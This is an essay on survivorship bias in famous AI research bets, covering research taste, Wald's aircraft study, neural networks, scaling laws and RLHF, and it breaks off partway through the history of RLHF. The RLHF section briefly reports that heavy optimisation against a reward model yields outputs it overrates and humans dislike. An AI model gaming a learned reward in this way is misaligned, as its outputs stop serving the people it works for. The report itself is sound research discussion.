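# Survivorship bias in celebrated AI research bets and its lessons for choosing alignment research

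## What research taste is and how survivorship bias could distort it

Research taste is the judgement that guides open-ended research decisions, especially which problem to work on and when to persist or stop. In artificial intelligence, people often learn about it from stories of researchers who backed an unpopular idea for years and turned out to be right. Ilya Sutskever appears in several of those stories. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, then co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what research taste is.

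Speaking only for himself, Sutskever said he is guided by an aesthetic sense of how AI ought to be. He gets it from thinking about people and brains, and the hard part is doing that thinking correctly. He considers the brain's folds incidental but its neurons essential, partly because there are so many of them, so the artificial neuron strikes him as a great idea. Similarly, he thinks a neural network should learn from experience because a brain does. He looks for beauty, simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain, all at once. The more of these an idea has, the more confidence he allows himself in a "top-down belief" that something like it has to work.

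That top-down belief gives the researcher a reason to keep debugging when experiments contradict it. When a test of a promising idea fails, the idea may be wrong or the code may contain a bug, and the failed run can look the same either way. A researcher who always trusted the data would sometimes drop a correct idea because of a bug.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it applies equally to someone whose idea is wrong. That person can also blame each failure on a bug, and will probably do so for longer the more beautiful the idea looks. So it matters a lot whether beauty, simplicity and resemblance to the brain are really signs that an idea will work. Sutskever's career is some evidence that they are, but it is awkward evidence. Patel asked him the question because he is reputed to have the best taste in AI research, and he has that reputation because he has been right, while people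 whose elegant, brain-inspired ideas came to nothing are seldom asked.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave a more modest account of taste in 2025. He thinks that talent plays a part but that people mostly learn taste much as a network learns, starting out badly tuned and needing many varied examples. How fast they learn depends on the feedback loop, the time and steps between a research decision and reliable evidence of whether it was right. The loop can take minutes or days for tactical choices, such as how to design an experiment or read a plot, but months or years for strategic ones, such as which problem to take on. The celebrated stories are about strategic taste, which is the slowest kind to develop.

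Nanda is warier than Sutskever of conviction, meaning a strong belief that a research direction will work, held before the evidence would persuade most experts. He grants that it helps people push through setbacks. But in his experience, people generally develop conviction well before their intuitions are correct, and he often mentors newcomers who start out far too attached to flawed ideas. He advises researchers to work with confidence but regularly step back and ask sceptically whether to continue. The two accounts are compatible if Sutskever's intuitions were already good by the time he relied on them, which may well be true. But that doesn't help researchers decide whether to trust their own convictions, since a strong belief feels much the same whether or not it is grounded in experience.

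Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, treats taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. At three a year, a researcher would get thirty in a decade, but only one from a bet that takes the whole decade to resolve. Olah therefore suggests quicker but noisier substitutes, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from one to ten, or watching what happens when somebody else tries an idea one has had. Olah also suggests reading the history of science and reflecting on why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. This is probably a good source of hypotheses, but such histories rarely say much about the directions that were rightly ignored.

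Recent attempts to measure the taste of AI systems face a related difficulty. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their benchmark fixes the problem in advance and measures only the experimental part. A researcher who matches a human expert's score with half the computation counts as having twice the taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also covers the choice of problem. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers the same research communities published in 2026, and finds that the AI systems fall well short.

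A measure of that sort handles contrarian bets poorly. A contrarian bet commits years of work or large resources to a direction most of the field thinks unpromising, so it would tend to score as bad taste until the field changed its mind. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on a forum for AI safety researchers, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. This definition has the opposite problem, because often nobody can tell which lines were productive until long afterwards.

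### The cases that go missing

When AI researchers talk about taste, they often cite three bets that had confident backers early on: neural networks, scaling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Much of the field dismissed the approach for long periods. Scaling means improving a model mainly by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human preferences scores highly, and it became a standard step in building chatbots.

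The stories can be accurate and still mislead, because they leave out people who were just as confident but failed. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter, such as success, while ignoring the rest.

The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald, of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, used data from planes that had returned from combat to study how vulnerable different parts of an aircraft were. According to a later note by his colleague W. Allen Wallis, quoted in Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes showed the most hits. Wald assumed that enemy fire struck all parts of the plane more or less evenly. If so, a part with few holes among the returning planes was a dangerous place to be hit,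 because planes hit there were less likely to come back.

Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of his wartime memoranda, works through a hypothetical example. Of 400 planes on a mission, 359 return, carrying 202 hits between them. The engines make up 27% of the surface but account for only 19% of those hits. The fuselage makes up 35% of the surface and accounts for 39%. From the number of planes lost and the hit counts on the rest, Wald first estimates that a plane survives any single hit with probability 0.85. He then multiplies this by the ratio between a part's share of the observed hits and its share of the surface:

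- for the engines, 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85 = 0.61
- for the fuselage, 0.386 / 0.346 × 0.85 = 0.95

A hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time, and a hit on the fuselage does so 5% of the time. Anyone who only counted holes would have armoured the fuselage.

Wald shows that damage to the returning planes is not enough to work out both where hits fall and how deadly they are. If every hole on those planes is in the front half, perhaps the enemy never hits the back half, or perhaps every hit there is fatal. Wald's solution was to get the distribution of hits from another source, either from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed. He also knew how many planes had taken off.

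Popular versions of the story add a good deal. Casselman found no recommendations about armour in the memoranda, though he concluded from Wallis's note that the core of the story is sound. In *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, Liu (2025) traced the familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web design conferences, who made up the dots for a slide around 2005 rather than using Wald's data.

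Someone trying to learn from celebrated research bets is worse off than Wald was. Nobody keeps a list of all the contrarian bets researchers have made, and there is no obvious equivalent of the dummy bullets. Suppose nearly all the successful contrarians had strong conviction. Conviction might be a sign that an idea is right. Or nearly everyone who spends ten years on an unpopular idea might have strong conviction, because those without it leave, in which case the failures had it too. The second possibility seems hard to dismiss, and interviews with the winners won't rule it out.

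Jerker Denrell, who studied organisational behaviour at Stanford, made a similar point about business. Krakovsky (2004) reports that he was at a talk where the speaker described people who had founded several companies as unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. It occurred to Denrell that a person needs the same qualities "to fail spectacularly", since a bad project does the most damage when its founder sticks with it and persuades others to pay for it. Failed firms are also harder to study because they tend to close or change course. Denrell thought that finding them would not fully solve the problem, because people who know the outcome call the same gamble visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed.

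The same issue arises in advice that researchers give each other. Olah collected a suggestion from Christian Szegedy, a deep learning researcher, who said that most of his mistakes came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody dismissed. Olah replied that there was a lot of truth in this, "but beware survivorship bias". Szegedy was comparing episodes within one career, which is better than studying famous people without a comparison group. But when a mentor talks someone out of an idea that would have failed, there is usually nothing to remember afterwards, so recollections like these probably undercount good criticism.

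### Three questions about conviction

Debates about conviction tend to confuse three questions that can have different answers. Is a research direction more likely to be right when researchers have conviction about it? Does conviction help a right direction succeed by keeping people working on it? And is it good for a field that some of its members have conviction?

When people treat a success story as a lesson in taste, most seem to mean that the researcher's belief tracked the truth. Showing this would require comparing the success rate of strong believers with a base rate, the share of all comparable bets that succeed, whatever their backers believed. If strong believers in unpopular directions succeed no more often than this, an observer can learn nothing about a direction from their belief in it. Sutskever's account implies that a top-down belief can track the truth when it rests on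 the right considerations, though Nanda's suggests that for most people, early on, it doesn't.

Conviction could help researchers make progress in a right direction even if it carried no information about which directions are right. An experiment with AI agents provides some evidence for this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of six agents the research questions of published papers, withheld the findings, and measured how many of the findings the agents recovered. A supervising agent held the others to their chosen directions for at least 60 turns and rejected nearly all requests to switch. Every 50 turns, each agent also had to review its own work from the standpoint of a human expert. One review prompt mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked on deep learning for years before it won wide recognition, and asks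 for a policy that will preserve the agent's taste after the next failed experiment.

When Du and Chung removed both the commitment and reflection mechanisms on one of the tasks, the share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 turns. This is modest support for persistence. There were only three runs per condition, and because the two mechanisms were removed together, the effect of each is unknown. The question also came from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had selected for an oral presentation, so there was definitely something to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show the downside of persisting when there is nothing to find.

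That cost can be substantial outside the laboratory. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looks at the years after AlexNet, when deep networks displaced older statistical methods, and finds that persistent researchers could lose impact during the shift. Although the shift vindicated long-time believers in neural networks, it gave people committed to other methods a reason to switch.

The field might gain from researchers' conviction even if most of them are wrong. If many people each spend years on a different long shot, the field may find things that a more cautious one would miss. Survivorship bias could contribute to this benefit. *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) presents a model in which biased information about how others' gambles paid off can drive innovation and risk taking, and also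 investment booms. A distorted picture of the odds might therefore harm the person who acts on it but benefit everyone else.

These distinctions matter for people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. They often have to choose between agendas, or sustained research programmes, and many of these give slow feedback. Someone who hears that researchers with conviction succeeded with neural networks, scaling and RLHF may take this as a reason to trust their own belief in an agenda. It is a reason only if people with strong conviction are more likely to be right. If conviction merely keeps people working, or helps the field by spreading them across agendas, a funder might have good grounds for supporting several stubborn groups at once, but each group would still have no particular reason to think its own agenda was right.

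## How neural networks and scaling won

Neural networks are probably the best-known contrarian bet in AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built early ones in the late 1950s. Most AI researchers had given up on them by the early 1970s, but after 2012 they took over the field. Geoffrey Hinton had backed them for forty years by then, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He clearly persisted, but it is less clear what he and the other believers foresaw. A researcher could be right that networks of simple units can learn almost anything and still be wrong about how to train them, what was holding them back and how long success would take.

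### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's machine, the perceptron, multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Whenever it gets an example wrong, a simple rule nudges the weights towards the right answer. This rule always finds weights that solve the problem if such weights exist. After a demonstration in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which sponsored Rosenblatt's work, expected the machine to walk, talk and one day be conscious.

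For many problems, though, no such weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out which ones in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest case asks the machine to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. Then:

- with both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t is at least 0
- with only the first input on, a must exceed t
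- with only the second input on, b must exceed t
- with both on, a + b must not exceed t

The two middle conditions imply that a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. Rosenblatt's machines also had a layer of fixed units in front of the adjustable weights, which can solve the problem when one of those units is connected to both inputs. Minsky and Papert's main theorems also cover these machines. They proved, for example, that a perceptron can compute whether an odd number of inputs is on only if at least one fixed unit is connected to every input, which is impractical for a large image.

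These theorems all concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Networks with several layers can solve the same problems, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert knew this. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. But others treated this conjecture as proven. Hinton, who arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, told Vassilis Galanos in a 2024 interview that the other students kept asking why he bothered, since Minsky and Papert had proved that neural networks were nonsense.

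Hinton suspects that Minsky and Papert wanted a learning method guaranteed to find the answer, like Rosenblatt's. He concedes that nobody has found one for deeper networks. Researchers eventually found a method that gives pretty good solutions without a guarantee. Sceptics' standard objection to such methods was that they would get stuck at a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though a much better set exists. Hinton says the sceptics repeated this for years without ever testing whether a stalled network was at a local optimum or merely on a plateau.

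On this narrow point, the believers in neural networks had the better argument, but they had little positive evidence. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton says they knew that neural networks had to be able to learn complicated things "because we've got a brain". This is a good reason to think that some network would work, but it doesn't show which one, how large it would have to be, or when anyone could build it.

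Hinton didn't know when neural networks would work. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just abandoned them for symbolic AI, which programs a computer to manipulate symbols according to rules. Hinton kept promising to switch too if his networks weren't working in six months, and then needed another six. He is glad he never said it would take fifty years. At the time, about forty researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Hinton thinks even prominent people on opposing sides of the debates over AI's prospects assumed that computers would not get a million times faster, and he thinks the assumption was reasonable.

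### Backpropagation and the missing ingredient

The method that eventually worked is backpropagation. It measures the error in a network's output, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Several people invented it independently, and Paul Werbos published what was probably the first proper version in his 1974 thesis. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams reinvented it in 1981, but dropped it after disappointing results on the one problem they tried.

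Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* in early 2026 that he had withdrawn as an author of a major book on neural networks shortly before publication because its main subject was backpropagation. He thought backpropagation was "a silly idea" and that Boltzmann machines were the future. These are networks whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their connections. He recalled in the Stockholm interview that he and his collaborator Terry Sejnowski found the learning rule for these machines so elegant that they were sure the brain must use it. He described the machines to Galanos as a great idea that never worked that well, although simplified versions did help revive interest in deep networks around 2006.

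The Boltzmann machine is an awkward case for Sutskever's view that elegance and correct inspiration from the brain justify more confidence in an idea, because it arguably had more of both than backpropagation did. Hinton was right about the general direction, but he applied much the same taste in choosing a method and backed the wrong one.

Hinton came back to backpropagation in 1985, and in 1986 he, Rumelhart and Williams published the paper that made it famous. One example in it was a small precursor to today's language models. Hinton had 112 facts about family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, and he trained a network on 104 of them to predict the last item from the first two. The network developed its own internal features for each person's generation, nationality and branch of the family. One referee later told Hinton that this example had persuaded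 him. Hinton and his colleagues thought they could now solve everything, given plenty of training data.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) described a controversy that researchers had settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. A reader in 1991 might have concluded that the believers had been right, but would probably have changed their mind ten years later. By the late 1990s, most serious machine learning researchers had moved to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes of examples by the widest margin. These took less expertise to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. For most of its history, then, the neural network programme had neither succeeded nor been shown not to work, and the verdict on it depended on when it was judged.

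In March 1995, two researchers at Bell Labs made two written bets, each for a dinner. Larry Jackel, who led a research group on adaptive systems, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why big neural networks trained on large datasets worked well. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that they wouldn't, on the condition that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

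Both predictions failed, since the theory had not arrived by 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. Hinton says both men were also wrong about what was holding the networks back. He blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, rather than a missing theory or some basic flaw.

The bet is better evidence than most recollections, because two well-informed people wrote down dated predictions before anyone knew the answer. Neither man mentioned computing power in his prediction. This is a little surprising, since two years earlier both had co-written *Learning Curves* (Cortes and colleagues, 1993), which forecast how a classifier would perform on a large dataset by fitting a curve to its errors on smaller ones. Their method was quite close to the scaling laws of the 2020s, but they used it to choose between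 classifiers. Vapnik also came closer than the result suggests, since he would probably have won a bet about which method most machine learning researchers preferred in 2005.

Hinton's diagnosis seems broadly right, but it leaves out problems with the methods of the time, and faster computers alone would not have been enough. Researchers usually started training with weights that were too small, so the signal used to correct them faded as it passed back through the layers. If each layer cuts the signal to a quarter, ten layers cut it to about a millionth. Networks that process sequences had a similar problem. In a retrospective published by Radical Ventures, an investment firm, Hinton recalls that Sepp Hochreiter solved it in 1997 with a design called the LSTM, but that it took another ten years for a demonstration on Arabic handwriting to convince many sceptics.

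It is also unclear when Hinton reached this diagnosis. He has said that he could have given it in the 1980s but that it wouldn't have convinced anyone. Yet he told Mitchell that during the long wait for more data and computing power, he and his colleagues didn't realise that the lack of these was the main problem. He discussed the subject again with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS at the end of 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) introduces the recording, and TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean* summarises it. According to the summary, Hinton said he "didn't really fully get the lesson until 2014" that bigger models simply work better. By then he had already won the ImageNet competition. Dean, whose 1990 undergraduate thesis was on spreading the training of neural networks over many processors, said his huge mistake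 was not making the network bigger as he added processors.

The less flattering versions are probably nearer the truth, since people rarely make up oversights of their own. They also fit the impression of the journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Wright doubts that even Hinton saw the whole picture at the time, and writes that the power of large language models was only vaguely implicit in the approach.

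A few people considered computing power most important. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that slow machines were a large part of AI's problem, and in 1998 he forecast that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s. So it was possible to recognize the importance of computing power early, but strong belief in neural networks apparently wasn't necessary for this and didn't help much.

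### Where the parts of AlexNet came from

The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which teams wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error if the right label wasn't among them. Support vector machines had won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 one. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, which got 15.3% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton told Mitchell that two of his most vigorous opponents saw the results and said he had been right, which he thinks almost never happens in science.

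AlexNet contained a few new ideas, but its basic design was old. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, a design Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs around 1990. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* compares a network LeCun described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, with AlexNet, which had eight layers and 60 million. The old design worked far better at a thousand times the size, as Hinton's diagnosis would predict. Neural networks had already slightly beaten the best existing technology in speech recognition in 2009, three years before they did so in vision. Hinton attributes this earlier success to the millions of training examples that speech researchers had thanks to an American defence research programme.

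Most of what made this size possible came from people who were not trying to help neural networks. Fei-Fei Li was hardly thinking about them when she began building the ImageNet dataset at Princeton in 2007. She had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied data. She planned to collect pictures through web search and pay students to check them, until she and a graduate student calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Then she heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and her team used it to finish in about two years. The full dataset had 14 million labelled images.

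The computing power came from graphics processing units, chips that Nvidia sold for video games and that do many simple calculations at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use these chips for other purposes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind uses such as weather simulation and the search for oil. Training a neural network also happens to divide up well into small parallel calculations. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in his bedroom on two gaming cards, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

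The believers deserve credit for spotting these tools early. A former student told Hinton about graphics processors around 2006, and by 2009 Hinton was urging a thousand researchers at a conference to buy them. When ImageNet came out, LeCun saw that a neural network could win the competition, but everyone he asked in his laboratory declined to work on it. Sutskever saw the same thing and pushed for the project, though Hinton, by his own account, didn't really want to do it. LeCun and Sutskever both made specific predictions that soon came true, but they made them when the dataset and the chips already existed. That made success much easier to predict than it had been for Hinton in Edinburgh in 1972.

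Understanding AI presents Hinton, Li and Huang as three visionaries who ignored their critics, but neither Li nor Huang had planned for neural networks. Both did have critics. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. If Li had listened to her mentor, there would have been no AlexNet in 2012, even though Hinton would have been just as convinced. Somebody else might have built a similar dataset a few years later, and the long-run outcome would probably have been the same, though the date and perhaps the people involved would have been different.

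Being in a small minority also helped with recruiting students. Hinton told Mitchell that because so few professors believed in neural networks, those few attracted the really good students who did, and he called this luck.

### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors and the popular AI programming languages of the 1980s suited symbolic AI. Neural networks became practical only later, with graphics processors that had been designed for another purpose. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores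 and four graphics processors.

If Hooker is right, the success of neural networks is weaker evidence of their backers' foresight than it seems, because the backers couldn't have known which chips the games industry would make cheap. Other ideas from the same period may have been as good but never had suitable hardware. But the same argument also makes failure less informative. Researchers who dropped neural networks in 1998 because they didn't work had learned mostly about the computers of the time. Luck with hardware doesn't fully explain the outcome either, because support vector machines also had fast computers and ImageNet in 2011 and gained very little from them. Neural networks had some real advantage that appeared once computers were good enough, as their backers had said all along it would.

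Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives believers more credit. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use ever more computing power have beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, researchers built in their own understanding of the subject, which was satisfying and helped for a while, but methods based on large-scale search or learning later overtook theirs. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge-based approach usually wins within the span of a typical research project.

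Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports crediting people who backed learning over hand-written rules, since they were right for decades before most of the field agreed, but it helps much less with choosing among learning methods. Boltzmann machines, backpropagation and support vector machines are all general learning methods, so a researcher who believed the lesson in 1985 could have spent the next decade on any of them. Sutton also wrote seven years after AlexNet and chose cases that were already settled. A fairer test would list the general methods that researchers in 1980 expected to improve with faster computers and count how many did.

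Hinton's own advice is more careful than the popular story about him. In the Stockholm interview he told young researchers not to give up on an unusual idea until they have worked out why it is wrong, and added that most such ideas are wrong. This is sensible for ideas that researchers can refute in a few weeks. It works less well for an idea whose real test needs computers that don't exist yet, because a researcher could follow the rule for a whole career without being able to find out why the idea is wrong. Hinton was in that position for years, and presumably so were others whose ideas never worked.

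He drew on a success story himself. At about nine, he heard a radio programme about continental drift, a theory that nearly all geologists had dismissed but that turned out to be true. He says the programme helped keep him going when computer scientists called neural networks nonsense. Geologists had also dismissed many theories correctly, and a programme about one of those would have been less encouraging.

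### How scaling became measurable

Belief in scaling also began as a hunch backed by a few examples. In a 2014 conference talk, Sutskever said that a very big network trained on a large enough dataset was guaranteed to succeed. According to TeamDay, Hinton and Dean's group at Google had an informal motto of "bigger model, more data, more compute". AlexNet and the rapid progress in machine translation that followed it supported this view, but nobody could yet say how much better a model ten times larger would be.

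In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on datasets of different sizes. In all four areas the error fell as a power law, meaning that each time the data grew by a given factor, the error shrank by a constant factor. Better network designs lowered the error at every size but didn't seem to make it fall any faster as the data grew.

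Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, depended smoothly on model size, data and computation. When they divided computation well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. The loss therefore fell slowly, by about 11% for ten times the computation, and halving it would take about a million times the computation. But some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how much additional computation would reduce the loss before paying for it.

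OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that loss stayed close to the curve predicted from smaller models as computation increased another hundredfold. GPT-3 could also perform many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, which the curve had not predicted.

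The next step showed that extrapolating from measurements can go wrong too. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra computation into a larger model. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model:

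| Model | Parameters | Training text, in word pieces | Word pieces per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both larger models on a wide range of tests. For two years, leading developers had been building models much too big for their data, partly because they trusted a carefully measured law. Tomer Porian and colleagues (2024) later traced the disagreement to technical choices, such as how Kaplan's team counted the computation in a network's last layer and how they tuned the training of small models. More computation did still lower the loss, but Kaplan's team had been wrong about how to divide it between model size and data.

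The claim that larger models would have a lower loss arguably stopped being a matter of conviction between 2017 and early 2020. In 2014 Sutskever was relying on judgement. By the time GPT-3's results came out, OpenAI had a curve of loss against scale that anyone could check with small, cheap models, and a lot of data supported the claim.

People mainly cared, though, about whether a lower loss would make a model useful, and the evidence on this came later. OpenAI could not tell from the power law whether a drop of a few per cent would let a model translate, write code or follow an argument, so paying for GPT-3 still took a good deal of conviction. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, but noted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

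Backers of scaling had a great advantage over backers of neural networks because they got feedback much faster. They could train a series of small models in a few weeks, plot the results and see whether the line was still straight. Hinton couldn't do this in 1975, because the smallest network that would have convinced anyone was far too large for his computer. Scaling became a safer bet as the measurements accumulated, so a researcher who joined in 2021 needed much less foresight than one who had joined in 2014. The web supplied most of the text for these models, as it had supplied the pictures for ImageNet. The network design surprised even some believers. Hinton told Mitchell that in 2012 his group hadn't really realised that neural networks would work for language, although their first impressive example had been about language.

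### The argument over scaling in 2026

Sutskever, one of the people most closely associated with scaling, now thinks its best period is over. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He argued that the supply of training text is finite, and that although making everything 100 times larger would certainly make a difference, he didn't believe it would transform what models can do. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He also thinks companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, so everyone did the same thing and there are now more companies than ideas.

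Sutskever pointed out that important ideas have often needed little computation at first. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. This weakens his argument somewhat. A small laboratory may be able to find a good idea with little computation, but telling it apart from fifty promising ideas that don't last could still take a lot. Sutskever also has an interest in the answer, since his company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and competes with firms that spend far more.

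In the interview, Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving for some time and then peter out, while companies went on earning enormous revenues. Anyone who took him to mean that progress was about to stop has been wrong so far. Models have improved quickly in the year since, and by late 2026 they can do many things that looked out of reach when he spoke. This progress is consistent with his prediction, and equally consistent with the view that scaling will keep producing gains for a long time.

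The two views would be hard to separate even with better data, because developers have changed their methods while increasing their budgets. By the time of the interview, Sutskever had heard that some companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, than for learning to predict text. He wasn't sure whether that should count as scaling or just as using a lot of resources. A clean test would increase everything except the method a hundredfold, but a company that could afford this would have little reason to keep its method fixed.

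Sutton also has doubts. In 2025 he suggested that large language models, which depend heavily on text written by people, could become another example of the bitter lesson if systems that learn from their own experience overtake them. Sutton and Sutskever have both been right about large questions before, which is a reason to listen to them. But many researchers who were right about scaling disagree with them, so a good record doesn't settle the matter. Sutskever expects a system that can learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years of the interview, so his new company is another bet that will remain unresolved until at least 2030.

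## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a research bet

RLHF succeeded commercially much faster than neural networks did. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, only about five years after the 2017 experiments that made RLHF look practical, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. RLHF also had a different purpose from the other two celebrated bets. Some of its main backers saw it as a first step towards aligning AI systems far more capable than any that existed, so its commercial success doesn't settle whether it served that purpose.

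### How it works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. A video game supplies one in the form of points. Nobody knows how to write one for a good summary, but people can usually look at two summaries and say which is better. RLHF turns these judgements into a reward:

1. People see two outputs for the same task and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each output a score that predicts these choices.
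3. They train the original model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Here that is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so surprising choices change the scores more.

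Once developers have a reward model, they can score millions of outputs without asking anyone. The danger is that the third step will find whatever the reward model overrates. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its starting point. They set the full reward for an output to

r − β log(p_new / p_old)

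where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to that output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an output ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. Optimising slightly against the reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people's preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

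### From Tetris to ChatGPT

Researchers were training programs with human feedback before the method became famous. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict these signals and chose the move it expected the trainer to like most. Human feedback made learning fast but didn't yet make the result very good. By its third game, the program was clearing about 66 lines, while the best of the programs that learned without a trainer cleared 5 and most cleared none. But 66 was also the peak Knox and Stone reported for their program, while some of the others went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after several thousand games.

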